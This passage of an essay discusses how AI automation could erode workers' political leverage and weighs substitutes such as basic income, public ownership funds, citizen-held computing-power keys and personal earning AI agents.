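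The period may also be shorter than they hoped. In April 2025 they calculated from METR's figures that AI would need almost seven years to handle month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI would handle such tasks with 50 percent reliability in under a year. Reaching 80 percent would take longer, and messy work that depends on context may take longer still, but seven years now looks much too long.

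### What could replace the power to stop work

Labor is harder to seize than money, because a ruler has to keep forcing people to work. Hadshar goes further and calls it a valuable good that nobody can seize, but slavery and serfdom show that this is too strong. A good substitute for labor as a source of political power should also be hard to take away, and people should be able to hurt those in power by withholding it.

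| Substitute | Can people withhold it? | How those in power could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | No | Stop paying it |
| Shares in companies or a public fund | Only as a group, by voting or selling | Tax or seize the shares, or weaken shareholders' votes |
| Personal control of computing power | Yes | Override the controls, or build data centers outside the scheme |
| A personal AI agent that earns income | Yes | Use other agents, or cut off its computing power |

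Basic income does the least to give people political power, however useful it is against poverty. It also doesn't replace everything else people get from work. In Jacobs' survey, most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of it.

Broad ownership is better, because shareholders have a legal claim and, in some cases, votes. Drago and Laine suggest a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies and a duty to pay citizens a fixed percentage. Norway shows that a democracy can run a similar fund well. But because the state manages such a fund, the fund protects people from companies much better than from their own government.

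In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease out. People could then withhold computing power, much as workers can withhold their work. If the keys covered half of all computing power and a third of citizens withheld theirs, a sixth of it would stand idle.

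One person's key would make almost no difference, so people would have to organize, as they do for a strike. People short of money would also be tempted to sign long leases. When Russia privatized its industry in the 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers for shares. Many citizens sold theirs cheaply, and a few people ended up with much of the economy. A ban on long leases would help. But computing power is in a limited number of large buildings, and a government that controls the buildings and the police could probably override the keys.

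For the longer term, Drago and Laine propose that everyone have an AI agent that acts on its owner's judgment and earns them money. They would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. An agent would be valuable to others only if its owner's taste or local knowledge added something that other agents lacked. The leverage this gives owners may therefore just be labor's leverage in another form, and it could disappear for the same reason.

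All these substitutes depend on laws that someone has to enforce. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote suggests that people should use their leverage to gain lasting rights while they still have it, because promises of money are easier to break. But their work on political transitions suggests that elites may try to take such rights back when democracy becomes expensive for them. Soldiers, judges and election officials can stop such an attempt by refusing to cooperate, which is a good reason to automate their jobs more slowly than most others.
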